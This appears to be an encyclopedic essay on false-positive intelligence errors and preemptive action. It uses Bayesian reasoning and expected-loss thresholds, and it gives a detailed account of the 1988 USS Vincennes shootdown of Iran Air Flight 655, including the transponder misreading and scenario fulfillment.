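# False-Positive Intelligence and Mistaken Preemptive Action

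## False positives and the decision to act first

A false positive in intelligence is an assessment that a threat exists when it does not. A false negative, or miss, is the opposite error. Misses are better known because the attacks that follow happen in public. A false positive does most of its harm when a government or commander acts on it before the supposed enemy has done anything. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they had mistaken for a fighter. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that officials had linked to chemical weapons. In 2002 and 2003 American and British intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had weapons that nobody found after the invasion.

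Anyone who acts under uncertainty will sometimes strike at a threat that does not exist, even after reasoning well. The harder question is when a warning is good enough to act on. Probability theory and decision analysis make that question precise, and a small example introduces most of the terms.

Heuer (1999) gives this example in the chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a volume of articles first written for internal use at the CIA. During the Vietnam War, a fighter strafes an American reconnaissance aircraft at twilight, and the American pilot identifies the attacker as Cambodian. In tests under similar conditions, with a sample of fighters that was half Cambodian and half Vietnamese, the pilot was right 80% of the time. But 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and 15% are Cambodian. The probability that the attacker was Cambodian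 is therefore 41%, though a common answer is 80%.

Out of 100 such encounters, 85 involve Vietnamese jets, and the pilot mistakes 17 of these for Cambodian ones. The other 15 involve Cambodian jets, and he recognises 12. He therefore reports a Cambodian fighter 29 times and is right in 12 of them.

| | Pilot reports "Cambodian" | Pilot reports "Vietnamese" |
|---|---|---|
| 15 Cambodian fighters | 12 correct | 3 misses |
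| 85 Vietnamese fighters | 17 false positives | 68 correct |

Suppose a commander means to bomb a Cambodian airfield if the attacker came from there, so that "Cambodian" stands for the threat. The base rate is the share of real threats among all cases, before any evidence about a particular one, and here it is 15%. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of real threats that the pilot identifies, which is 12 of 15, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that he wrongly flags, which is 17 of 85, or 20%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are real threats, which is 12 of 29, or 41%. It depends on the base rate as well as the pilot's accuracy. The action threshold is the probability of a threat above which the commander acts. A commander with a 50% threshold should not bomb on this report, but one with a 25% threshold should.

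Two of these figures are easy to confuse. The pilot mistakes 20% of Vietnamese jets for Cambodian ones, but 59% of his Cambodian sightings are false, and someone who asks how often he is wrong could mean either. Heuer calls ignoring the 85% figure the base-rate fallacy and reports that people commit it less when the figure seems causally relevant. When told that the two air forces are equal in size but that Vietnamese jets commit 85% of the harassment, most people put the odds near 50-50, which is close to the right answer, even though the calculation has not changed.

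### Wrong object, wrong capability, wrong intent

A threat assessment can go wrong in at least three ways. An observer can misidentify the object, as when a radar crew takes an airliner for a fighter. An observer can identify the object correctly but misjudge the capability, as when a laboratory does belong to a hostile owner but the suspected weapons do not exist. Or an observer can be right about both but misjudge the intent, as when a well-armed army across the border is there for an exercise. Blaming the wrong party is an error similar to the first. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), a study of how allies might vote on retaliation, counts both accidental false detections and real attacks that the allies attribute to the wrong adversary as false attacks.

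More sensors and more time help a good deal in identifying an object. They help less in judging capability, because weapons programmes are kept in guarded places and no search covers everything. Intent is the hardest of the three to judge. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, points out that visible objects and actions reveal intentions only to a limited degree, and that even conspicuous preparations may be a feint or a defensive measure. It also distinguishes doubt caused by poor information, which better collection can reduce, from doubt that remains even with good intelligence because the enemy may not have decided yet or something may divert him.

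A threat is real only if all three judgments are true, so their probabilities multiply. An analyst who is 70% sure of the object, 70% sure of the capability given the object, and 70% sure of the intent given both should be about 34% sure of the threat. A fourth 70% step lowers this to 24%. Heuer describes how people tend to average the steps instead, which leaves them at 70%. He also describes how a plausible extra detail makes a scenario feel more likely, even though it can only lower the probability. Organisations also become overconfident through layering, which means building a judgment on earlier ones without carrying their uncertainty forward. For example, one office decides what a building is, a second takes that as given and works out what it could make, and a third writes about what the owner plans.

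The type of error that matters most depends partly on how soon the attack is expected. Preemptive action means acting first against an attack that the actor believes is imminent, as Israel did against Egypt in 1967. Preventive action targets a threat that the actor expects later, as in Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi nuclear facility at Osirak. RAND finds that poor information is the main problem when the threat seems imminent, since the enemy either is about to attack or is not. It also finds that the more distant the threat, the more it matters that the future is still undecided. The two terms are easily confused, and the 2002 US National Security Strategy used "preemptive" for both.

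### One suspect site and one report

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, does for any report what the table did for the pilot. Take a single suspect site. Before any specific report arrives, analysts give it a 5% chance of housing a weapon. They have a source, whether a sensor, an informant or a piece of software, that flags 90% of real weapon sites and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The source flags this site. The probability of a weapon is then the chance of a correct flag divided by the chance of any flag at all:

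(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.045 / 0.0925 ≈ 49%

Even after a report from a source that most people would call excellent, the probability that the site holds weapons is slightly below half, for the same reason as in the Vietnamese case. Among 2,000 sites like this one, 100 hold weapons. The source flags 90 of those, but it also flags 95 of the 1,900 sites without weapons, so only 90 of the 185 flagged sites hold weapons.

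The result depends heavily on the starting figure, or prior. With a prior of 1%, the same report yields a 15% chance of a weapon, and with a prior of 20% it yields 82%. Analysts seldom know the prior well, and they can easily count the same evidence twice. If a suspicious shipment drew attention to the site and the 5% prior already accounts for it, the shipment should not be counted again as new evidence. Making the source miss fewer weapons can also make its reports less reliable. If a looser criterion raises detection from 90% to 99% but also raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 20%, a flag means only a 21% chance of a weapon at the 5% prior. The voting rules in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* involve the same tradeoff, since a rule under which allies leave fewer real attacks unanswered also makes them more likely to retaliate by mistake.

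A second report can raise the probability of a weapon a great deal or not at all, depending on whether it is independent of the first. The 5% prior is odds of 1 to 19. Each independent flag multiplies the odds by 18, which is the 90% detection rate divided by the 5% false-positive rate. The first flag therefore raises the odds to 18 to 19, or about 49%, and a second raises them to 324 to 19, or about 94%. Independent here means that if the site is harmless, an error by the first source does not make an error by the second more likely. A second report that merely copies the first would have arrived whether or not the site held a weapon, so the probability stays at 49%.

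Most real cases fall between the two. Suppose a second analyst works partly from the same photographs as the first, and so agrees with a correct flag 95% of the time and repeats a mistaken one half the time. His agreement multiplies the odds by 1.9, which raises the probability only to 64%. Two agencies that unknowingly quote the same informant are in this position or a worse one, but a reader who sees two separate reports will tend to treat them as independent and put the probability at 94%. Errors that sources share because they use the same data, methods or assumptions are called correlated errors. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) handles the problem by giving each source a single unknown reliability that covers all its signals, so that a source does not gain credibility by repetition.

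Under Bayes' rule, the possible findings cannot all raise suspicion. If an independent second source examines the site and does not flag it, the probability falls from 49% to 9%. Silence can raise or lower suspicion. In their reconstruction of the weeks before Pearl Harbor, Blum and Paté-Cornell conclude that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information and that analysts at the time misread it. *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) describes something close to a breach of Bayes' rule before the Iraq war, when a disclosure of weapons would have suggested that there were more, a denial counted as stonewalling, and inspectors who found nothing persuaded nobody.

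This reasoning assumes that the probabilities are known, but for most intelligence questions no one has a tested detection rate, because the situation is one of a kind, and the analyst's probability is a personal judgment. Zlotnick, in the CIA article *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, accepts that the evidence is usually incomplete and that conclusions therefore come with hedges such as "very likely" or "better than even chance". Readers can interpret such hedges very differently. Heuer tells of an analyst who wrote that a cease-fire "could be broken within a week" and meant a chance of about 30%. A colleague who had helped to write the article took it to mean about 80%. If someone had been relying on that sentence to decide whether to act, the two readings might well have led to opposite decisions.

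### Where to draw the line

Where the line belongs depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that the threat is real. Let C be the cost of a mistaken strike, meaning how much worse it is to have hit a harmless site than to have left it alone. Let L be the cost of a missed attack, meaning how much worse it is to suffer the attack than to have struck first. A strike is mistaken with probability 1 − p, so it carries an expected loss of (1 − p)C. Holding back is mistaken with probability p and carries an expected loss of pL. Striking has the lower expected loss when

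(1 − p)C < pL, which rearranges to p > C / (C + L).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to C. If they are equal, it is 50%. If L is nine times C, it is 10%. Ten strikes at exactly that threshold would hit, on average, nine harmless sites and one real one. The nine mistakes would lose 9C and the one success would save 9C, so the decision-maker would break even. Above 10%, he would come out ahead on average. The site with one report, at 49%, is well above that threshold. So a policy of acting on reports that are probably false can be defended, and a mistaken strike under such a policy does not by itself show that anyone reasoned badly.

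RAND observes that if there is only a 50-50 chance that the enemy is determined to attack, striking first is as likely to make things worse as to make them better. That is true of the odds, but the decision also depends on the stakes. The National Security Strategy of 2002 made the same point: "The greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction". Stern and Wiener calculate that a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 500,000 people means an expected 5,000 deaths a year. The loss is greater still if people dread one mass disaster more than the same number of separate deaths. On such numbers, they allow that even a low probability of Iraqi weapons could have justified precautionary action, judged beforehand, if the war's expected costs were low, though they doubt that anyone made the calculation carefully.

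Richard Posner (2004), an American judge, gave the best-known defence of this reasoning in *Preventive War Commentary*. He held that a rational decision to go to war compares the costs and benefits to the nation, and that a lack of imminence affects this comparison but does not settle it. He granted that a distant threat is hard to measure, citing the missing Iraqi weapons as a good illustration, but did not find this a compelling argument against preventive war. Eric Posner and Alan Sykes (2005), in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, modelled the use of force against "rogue" states and concluded that the law's exception for self-defence might properly extend to preemption under certain conditions.

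International law mostly sets a high threshold that does not fall as L grows. By the traditional criteria, as RAND sets them out, a state that strikes first must be certain or nearly certain that an attack is imminent, and most legal scholars hold that the size of the feared harm makes no difference. The formula would give a threshold of 95% only if a mistaken strike were nineteen times as harmful as a missed attack. Few people would defend that ratio for a nuclear attack, so the legal rule needs another justification, chiefly doubt that governments can be trusted to judge the formula's inputs.

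### Objections to the calculation

One doubt is that C is too low. Posner's comparison counts costs "to the nation", so it includes deaths in the country attacked only to the extent that they harm the attacker. Governments also tend to underestimate the costs they do count. Stern and Wiener report that the Bush administration appeared to expect the Iraq war to cost under $100 billion. Before the invasion, the economist William Nordhaus had estimated a cost of between $99 billion and $1.9 trillion over a decade, excluding casualties, and had noted that such forecasts are usually too low. Direct American spending passed $150 billion in little more than two years. RAND adds costs that arise later and elsewhere: weaker norms against striking first, hostile states rushing to acquire a deterrent, and less belief in the next warning.

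If L is nine times the estimated C, and the true C is three times the estimate, the threshold rises from 10% to 25%. For the site at 49%, the strike remains justified unless the true C is more than about eight and a half times the estimate. That would be a large error, but Nordhaus's low and high cases differ by a factor of nineteen. For weaker reports, between 10% and 25%, ordinary optimism about the costs is enough to make an unjustified strike look justified.

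The figure for L is even less certain, because it estimates the loss from an event that has not happened. As L grows against a fixed C, the threshold approaches zero. Once L exceeds nineteen times C, the threshold drops below 5%, and the site in the example qualifies for a strike on its prior alone, with no report. *Invading the Moon* (Healy, 2004) relays a satire in which a commentator called the Medium Lobster applies the method to an attack from the moon. The probability is minuscule, but the loss includes the end of civilisation and all life on earth, so the method favours striking first. A large enough guess at L can outweigh any evidence that the site is harmless. The probability also involves guesswork. Heuer notes that building a detailed scenario of an unlikely event makes it easier to imagine and so raises its perceived likelihood. Officials who spend the most time on a catastrophe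 are therefore apt to overrate both its size and its probability.

Crooked Timber's *Consequentialism for beginners* (2004) argued that a general ban on striking first may work better than judging each case on its merits, even though the ban will be wrong in some cases. Perfectly rational reasoners would do better without the ban, but people are not perfectly rational, and they reason worst about improbable catastrophes of incalculable size. Some feared losses (L) really are enormous, and a rule that ignores them will one day allow great harm. But when a decision depends entirely on L, it depends on the quantity people know least about.

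The formula also offers only two choices, and leaving out milder responses probably distorts it more than anything else. Suppose C is 10, L is 90, and a third course, such as closer surveillance, inspection or a guard on the likely targets, adds a loss of 2 whether or not the threat is real and stops nineteen attacks in twenty. Its expected loss is 2 + 4.5p, against 10(1 − p) for a strike and 90p for doing nothing. Doing nothing is now best below about 2%, the third course from there to about 55%, and a strike above that. The probability at the site with one report, almost five times the old threshold, is now too low for a strike, but two independent reports are enough. The result depends on how well the third course works. If it lets through one attack in ten instead of one in twenty, the threshold for a strike falls to 42% and the single report is again enough.

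Doctors have used two thresholds of this kind for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives one probability of disease below which a physician should withhold treatment and another above which he should treat at once. Between the two, he should test first. In intelligence, the equivalent of testing is waiting for another signal. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, the analyst decides in each period whether to raise an alert or hold off, weighing what the next signal might reveal against the lead time that a response needs. There is a real case for acting on thin evidence when that lead time is about to run out. The Cuban missile crisis illustrates the opposite situation. By RAND's account, some chance that measures short of attack would work was reason enough to try them, given the risk of opening hostilities against Soviet forces.

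### Why the error is hard to prove afterwards

Suppose the government strikes when the probability that the site holds a weapon is 49%, and no attack follows. Either the strike destroyed a weapon or the site never held one. No attack would be expected in either case, so the lack of one, like a copied report, leaves the probability at 49%. If the government had kept watching the site instead, months without an attack would slowly have made it more likely that the site was harmless. An attack after the strike would also prove little, because it could be revenge for the strike, though it would look like confirmation of the original suspicion.

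The three kinds of error also differ in how likely they are to be discovered. A mistake about the object usually comes to light because the wreckage of an airliner differs from that of a fighter. A mistake about capability may stay hidden because the strike destroys equipment, records and residues, and the staff scatter. The owner's denials sound like those of a guilty owner, and an empty ruin is consistent with the weapons having been moved in time. Stern and Wiener call the Iraq invasion "a serious false positive" but concede that the weapons might have existed and gone elsewhere. That verdict was possible only because an occupying army let search teams spend more than a year on the ground, which a bombing raid does not. A mistake about intent may never be discovered, since an enemy who Posner says "might have changed his mind" no longer has the chance to show it.

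It is also hard to say whether a whole policy of striking first has made anyone safer, because no one can observe what would have happened without it. Stern and Wiener expect that, even after years with or without further attacks, it will be very difficult to tell how frequent attacks would have been without the Iraq war. A missed attack, by contrast, is obvious once it happens. An intelligence service that learns from the errors it can see will therefore count nearly all of its missed attacks but only some of its mistaken strikes, and will underestimate its false-positive rate.

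## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died. The crew thought they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack them. The mistake came to light the same day because the airliner failed to arrive. The case is unusually well documented because the ship's computers recorded the radar tracks, the transponder signals and many of the operators' button presses.

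The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared those tapes with the crew's testimony. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry and reported on 28 July. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added endorsements in August. All three held that the ship's captain, Will Rogers, had acted reasonably, but disagreed about which of the crew's errors had mattered.

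### The attack on the USS Stark

American warships were in the Persian Gulf to protect tankers during the Iran-Iraq War. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi pilot attacked the frigate USS *Stark* by mistake and killed 37 sailors. The crew made a false-negative error, because they knew the aircraft was approaching but did not fire at it.

The rules of engagement changed as a result, lowering the threshold for action. According to Crowe, the new rules made clear that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at and had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships. A captain still had to identify an aircraft positively before engaging it, unless it had committed a hostile act or shown hostile intent. So a captain could fire on an unidentified aircraft if its behaviour seemed threatening enough.

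Two other instructions had a similar effect. One told crews to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy" (Crowe's endorsement gives the label as "unidentified assumed hostile"). The other, from 1986, warned that the most serious danger was a suicide attack by a craft that seemed to be operating normally until the last moment. Crews were therefore to presume that a pilot flying from Iran was hostile until he showed otherwise, and the 1986 warning gave them reason to doubt that normal behaviour showed he was harmless.

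The crew also had recent reasons to expect an attack. Iran had moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas on 25 June. During a battle with American ships on 18 April, eleven Iranian F-4 fighters had taken off from the same airfield. Intelligence officers had warned of some kind of assault over the weekend of 4 July.

But the airfield also served civilian passengers, and its ordinary traffic gives a rough base rate. The U.S. Department of Defense report lists six civilian flight numbers leaving Bandar Abbas that Sunday. The F-14s had been flying about one patrol a day, and the F-4s had flown 25 two-aircraft patrols in the first half of June. By those figures, about one departure in three was military, and nearly all the military flights were patrols. Iranian fighters had rarely attacked ships since August 1986. A gun battle nearby would have raised the chance of an attack, but nobody can say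 by how much.

In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. But crews challenged only aircraft that already looked suspicious, so these numbers are weak evidence of what an unidentified aircraft that has just taken off is likely to be. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control centre in a single week of July 1988.

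### Seven minutes

On the morning of 3 July, the crew of the frigate USS *Elmer Montgomery* saw Iranian gunboats gather around merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz. At 06:15 Greenwich time, one of the gunboats fired on a helicopter from the *Vincennes*. Both American ships closed on the boats at high speed and opened fire at 06:43. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule. The control tower did not warn the flight's pilot about the battle.

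The radar on the *Vincennes* picked up the airliner almost at once, at a range of 47 nautical miles, and an operator gave it the standard "assumed enemy" label. Radio warnings began at 06:49. At 06:50 the identification supervisor announced a military transponder code and a possible F-14. In the same minute one of the ship's two main guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information center, where the officers directed the fighting.

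At 06:51 Rogers's air-warfare adviser reported an inbound F-14 to Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander, and proposed firing on it when it was 20 miles away unless it turned away. Less agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. Around the same time another officer, who had noticed the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and told Rogers it was possibly a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

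When the aircraft reached 20 miles, Rogers held his fire because the ship had detected no radar signals from it that would match an F-14. He had the crew illuminate it with fire-control radar. In the last minute he heard that it was descending and speeding up. He turned the firing key at 06:54:05, and the missiles hit 38 seconds later, eight miles from the ship. Fogarty calculated that Rogers had known of a possible threat for three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. Crist put the time Rogers really had to decide at less than a minute.

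The table sets the records beside the crew's beliefs.

| Cue | Recorded data | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, for the whole flight | One Mode II reading, code 1100, which the crew linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | A descent in the last 15 miles; 7,800 feet in the ship's later report |
| Speed | 371 knots at 16 miles, 385 at launch | Accelerating; 445 knots in the later report |
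| Course | Headings between 202 and 211 degrees, inside a corridor 20 miles wide | Off the usual line and moving into an attack position |
| Schedule | Due out at 06:20 on Sundays; left at 06:47 | No matching flight |
| Radio | No answer to the ship's warnings; a routine position report to Bandar Abbas | A pilot ignoring warnings |
| Radar signals | None detected | An F-14 flying with its radar off |

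Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if his only source of tactical information had been the ship's own computer system.

### One transponder reading

Aircraft carry a transponder that answers coded radio queries as part of a system called identification friend or foe. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III, but Mode II is military, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft equipped for it. A Mode II reply from this aircraft would therefore have been nearly conclusive evidence that it was military, so the important question was whether the reply had come from this aircraft.

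Fogarty concluded that the airliner had not sent the military identification signal reported aboard the Vincennes. The identification supervisor had selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen followed the aircraft, but the small zone from which his equipment accepted replies stayed over the airfield until someone moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals much farther than usual, so a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply. Crist found this plausible but noted that nobody could verify the source.

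The reading appeared only once, in the first minutes of the flight. Another operator queried the aircraft again immediately afterwards and got only Mode III. By Bayes' rule, that second result should have lowered the probability of an F-14 considerably, but by then the identification was spreading. An operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens in front of Rogers, and the air-warfare adviser passed the identification to Less.

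Less had no usable live data link, and all he knew about the aircraft was what the *Vincennes* had told him. His agreement may have sounded like a second opinion, but he agreed partly because the ship had identified the aircraft as an F-14. This was the simplest form of layering, and it took about a minute.

### Cues that fitted both answers

The Navy sent its warnings on two distress frequencies, one military and one international. Sources put the total between nine (Fogarty's summary) and twelve (Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci's account). Airliners do not normally listen to the military channel, and the task force had told arriving ships in a briefing that "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft". Silence on that channel was therefore not evidence of whether an aircraft was civilian or military.

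Messages on the international channel were a better test, but still not a good one. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to that channel because he was busy with the climb and two traffic control centres. Even if he had heard the messages, he might not have realised that "unidentified aircraft on course 207" meant him. The ship had one suitable radio, and retuning it to talk to civilian controllers could take more than an hour.

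Rogers and his officers also gave great weight to the aircraft's constant bearing and decreasing range, which is how an attacker approaches. But at the end the *Vincennes* was about one mile from the centreline of the airway to Dubai, so almost any airliner on that route would have flown toward it.

When the aircraft appeared, the identification supervisor checked the airline schedule but failed to find a match. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, attributes this partly to the darkness of the room, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late take-off. The task force had first sent its ships airline schedules only five days earlier.

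Fogarty listed sixteen factors behind the decision to fire, but few were both true and more likely for a fighter than for an airliner. Some were background, such as the attack on the *Stark* and the holiday warnings, and others would have applied to any departure on that route. The reports that the aircraft was descending and sending a Mode II code were false, and a suicide attack was possible with any aircraft.

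### Scenario fulfillment

The tapes and the crew's memories disagreed so badly that Fogarty asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. Using their advice, he wrote that stress, task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. His main example was the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept the air picture and reported it over an internal voice circuit. Fogarty wrote that after the Mode II report, the petty officer seems to have distorted the data in "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario", which the report calls scenario fulfillment.

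The crew already had a story in which Iranian gunboats attacked, a fighter came to help them, and an Iranian patrol aircraft to the west supplied it with targeting information. Once they took the Mode II reading to identify the fighter, they expected its pilot to ignore warnings, close in and dive. An operator glancing at changing numbers in a noisy, tilting room may then see the number he expects, or remember having seen it. Crist quotes the medical experts as saying that in such a state "the mind may reject incongruent data". The operator is not lying, and he need not have searched selectively for supporting evidence, as people do in more familiar kinds of confirmation bias.

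The coordinator thought the officer in charge of the ship's own air defence was weak, so he took on a leading role himself. That officer had not finished qualifying for the post, and the tapes show him repeatedly pressing the wrong buttons in the last minute. The coordinator told investigators that he used every gap on the circuit to repeat his reports, and by the end he was shouting. Captain Rogers's adviser passed on the mistaken reports without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", he testified. Rogers, who was watching the gunboats on his own display, trusted the adviser.

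Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe said it was unclear whether they had reached that view independently. They shared a voice circuit and an expectation, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than four separate instrument readings.

Scenario fulfillment is a diagnosis made after the fact. The medical team arrived after the formal hearings had ended, and Fogarty hedged with "may have" and "appears". The idea is also hard to refute, because it can explain almost any error that matches what people expected.

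### Why the crew reported a descent

Crowe called the altitude error by far the most puzzling mistake and acknowledged that the investigation had failed to reconcile the reports with the data. According to Fogarty, the information reaching Rogers was correct until about 06:53:45, when the aircraft was roughly 15 miles away. The false reports came in the 20 seconds or so before he turned the key. The internal circuit that carried them is not on the list of circuits the ship recorded, so their wording survives only in testimony.

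Fogarty offered a simple explanation other than distortion under stress. The coordinator may have called out only the falling range, which his listeners mistook for altitude, or he may have confused the two figures on his screen.

Rogers had another explanation, involving the track numbers that the computers assigned to aircraft. The *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner as 4474, while the frigate USS *Sides*, 18 miles away, tracked it as 4131. The ships shared data automatically, and at 06:48 the system recognised that the two tracks were one aircraft and kept only 4131. Three minutes later the British destroyer HMS *Manchester* transmitted the number 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. In Cox's account, Rogers then asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the strike aircraft, an American jet on its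 way down to an aircraft carrier.

Good evidence supports part of this. The tapes show that at 06:52 someone on the *Vincennes* called up track 4474 for five seconds, at 110 miles, 11,900 feet and 448 knots. That speed nearly matches the 445 knots the crew later reported for the airliner, which never exceeded about 385 knots in the recorded timeline. Fogarty ruled out a data-link mix-up, reasoning that no two aircraft had carried the airliner's track number, 4131, at the same time. His finding does not cover the possibility that someone called up an old track number after it had been reassigned to something else.

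Other details fit less well. The coordinator remembered the number changing while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles out. Track 4474 also left the ship's system 40 seconds after that five-second look, no later than about 06:53:45, just as the reports to Rogers were becoming false. The figure of 7,800 feet probably came from the falling wreckage. Fogarty traced one operator's memory of it to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

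Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, compared the taped data statistically with the crew's recollections. She found support for Rogers's explanation and concluded that stress had mattered less than Fogarty thought. Her main finding was that the crew had confused two aircraft, largely because nothing in the system corrected the mistake. She worked from the unclassified record and interviews with Rogers, who had an interest in the answer. *The Vicennes incident*, a later work by researchers at the same school, treats the swapped number as only one possible explanation.

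Cox presents the swapped number as settled fact, which goes further than the evidence. The swap explains the reported speed well and could have given someone an early impression of a diving aircraft, but it explains the final reports poorly. The two theories are compatible, since a crew that already expected a dive would have more readily accepted a true answer about the wrong aircraft. Investigators could not extract the data that might have settled the matter, which would have shown what Rogers, his adviser and his tactical action officer did at their consoles. Under either theory, the check that Crist faulted the adviser for omitting would probably have caught the error.

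### The view from the Sides

The *Sides* had a less capable radar than the *Vincennes*, but its crew identified the aircraft more accurately. They saw it climbing and read a civilian-type transponder code. Two sailors thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca and remembered telling the officer on watch, who did not remember hearing this. An observer described growing excitement in the room, with people shouting that it was a commercial aircraft.

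The ship's captain, Commander David Carlson, told investigators he judged the aircraft no threat because it would not pass close to his ship, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, nobody had detected a fighter's radar, and earlier flights had proved harmless. Cox adds that Carlson aimed his missile radar at the aircraft to provoke a reaction. A fighter, unlike an airliner, would probably have had a receiver to alert its pilot. When the aircraft did not react, Carlson leaned toward thinking it was an airliner. The crew of the *Vincennes* also illuminated the aircraft and got no reaction, but did not draw that conclusion.

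Carlson had some advantages. Nobody was shooting at him, the aircraft was not flying toward him, and no one on his ship had seen a Mode II code. He also had less at stake if he was wrong, and part of his reasoning concerned only the danger to the *Sides*, which was easier to judge than whether the aircraft was an airliner.

Carlson did not pass his assessment on. Cox attributes this to Carlson's assumption that the *Vincennes*, with the Navy's most advanced radar, had a better picture than he did. The ship had excellent data, but its crew was no longer reading them correctly. Researchers have since studied deference to supposedly superior machines in the laboratory, though Carlson was deferring to a crew as well as a machine. Because he kept silent, Rogers and Less did not hear his dissent, the only independent judgment available.

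The disagreement became public within weeks. In July 1988, the Los Angeles Times ran a Reuters story, *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*, in which unnamed officials said that the *Sides* and the *Montgomery* had both seen the airliner level or climbing. They were right about the *Sides*, but Fogarty found that the *Montgomery* had never had the aircraft on its radar.

### The defence of the captain and his critics

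Crowe defended Rogers by going through the errors and arguing that none was critical. Without the Mode II reading, he wrote, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. An attacker might use a civilian code or hide in an air corridor, and an aircraft nine miles away could attack even from 13,000 feet. Because the contact had come from a military airfield during a battle, he argued, Rogers had every right to suspect it "until proved otherwise", and it never was. Waiting was also dangerous, because Iran's Maverick missiles could reach 13 miles and the ship's own defences became less effective inside ten.

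This argument about time and risk is serious, but it dismisses each innocent sign because an attacker might have faked it. Nearly every airliner would show a civilian code and a steady climb inside a corridor, while only some attackers would. If these signs are disregarded, an airliner whose pilot does not answer the radio can do almost nothing to appear innocent. Fogarty himself called altitude one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft had no hostile intent. Crist thought the false report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted that it was decisive.

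Under the formula from the previous section, the standard of proof depended heavily on the feared loss. If only deaths count and a harmless contact would be an airliner with 290 people aboard, the threshold for shooting is 290 / (290 + 37), or 89%, when holding fire on a real attacker would lead to 37 deaths, as on the *Stark*. The threshold falls to 45% when holding fire would lead to 350 deaths. Both figures give passengers' and sailors' lives equal weight and assume that a real attack would succeed. The rules did not require Rogers to weigh lives this way, and his primary responsibility was to defend his ship.

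The task force's orders included steps between a radio call and a missile, such as flares, searchlights and warning shots. The timeline of the engagement includes radio warnings and the use of fire-control radar, but none of those steps. They might have achieved little at ten miles in haze, with one gun jammed and the other in use.

Crowe also argued that Iran bore the principal responsibility because it had started the surface battle and let an airliner fly into it. That claim depends on how the battle began. The fuller version of the U.S. Department of Defense report contains a one-line finding that the *Vincennes* entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight. The line is blank in the version the Pentagon released in August 1988. Crowe had told the press that the ship was in international waters, and he later admitted this was wrong.

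The rules allowed a ship to pursue attackers into Iranian waters while they remained an imminent threat, and Fogarty held that Rogers had applied them correctly. Cox is much more critical. He writes that the gunboats had fired only a short burst near the helicopter, probably as a warning, and were not attacking merchant ships at the time. In his account, Rogers broke standing orders when he entered Iranian waters, and Less did not know where the ship was when he gave permission to open fire. Earlier that morning, Rogers had left his assigned station for the strait, and a superior had ordered him back.

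If Cox is right, part of Crowe's defence fails. Crowe listed six problems that Rogers "could not control or discount", beginning with the gunboat battle and ending with the shortage of time. But Rogers had some control over whether there was a battle, and his ship was near the airway because of where he chose to fight. Even if he responded reasonably in the last four minutes, he could still be responsible for his decisions in the hours before.

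Nobody faced discipline. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Carlucci withdrew a letter of censure that one officer had already received. Rogers received the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour. Cox reports that other officers, including captains who had been on the scene, thought Rogers's aggressiveness had created the situation he faced.

### Displays, training and TADMUS

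The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missiles and can follow many aircraft at once. Investigators found that it had worked as designed. It could not identify aircraft types, and its operators could not tell a large contact from a small one. The large screens that Rogers watched showed each aircraft's position, course, speed and label, but not its live altitude. To learn whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read its altitude on a small console, remember it and compare it with the next reading. The mistaken "F-14" label was therefore easier to see than the evidence against it.

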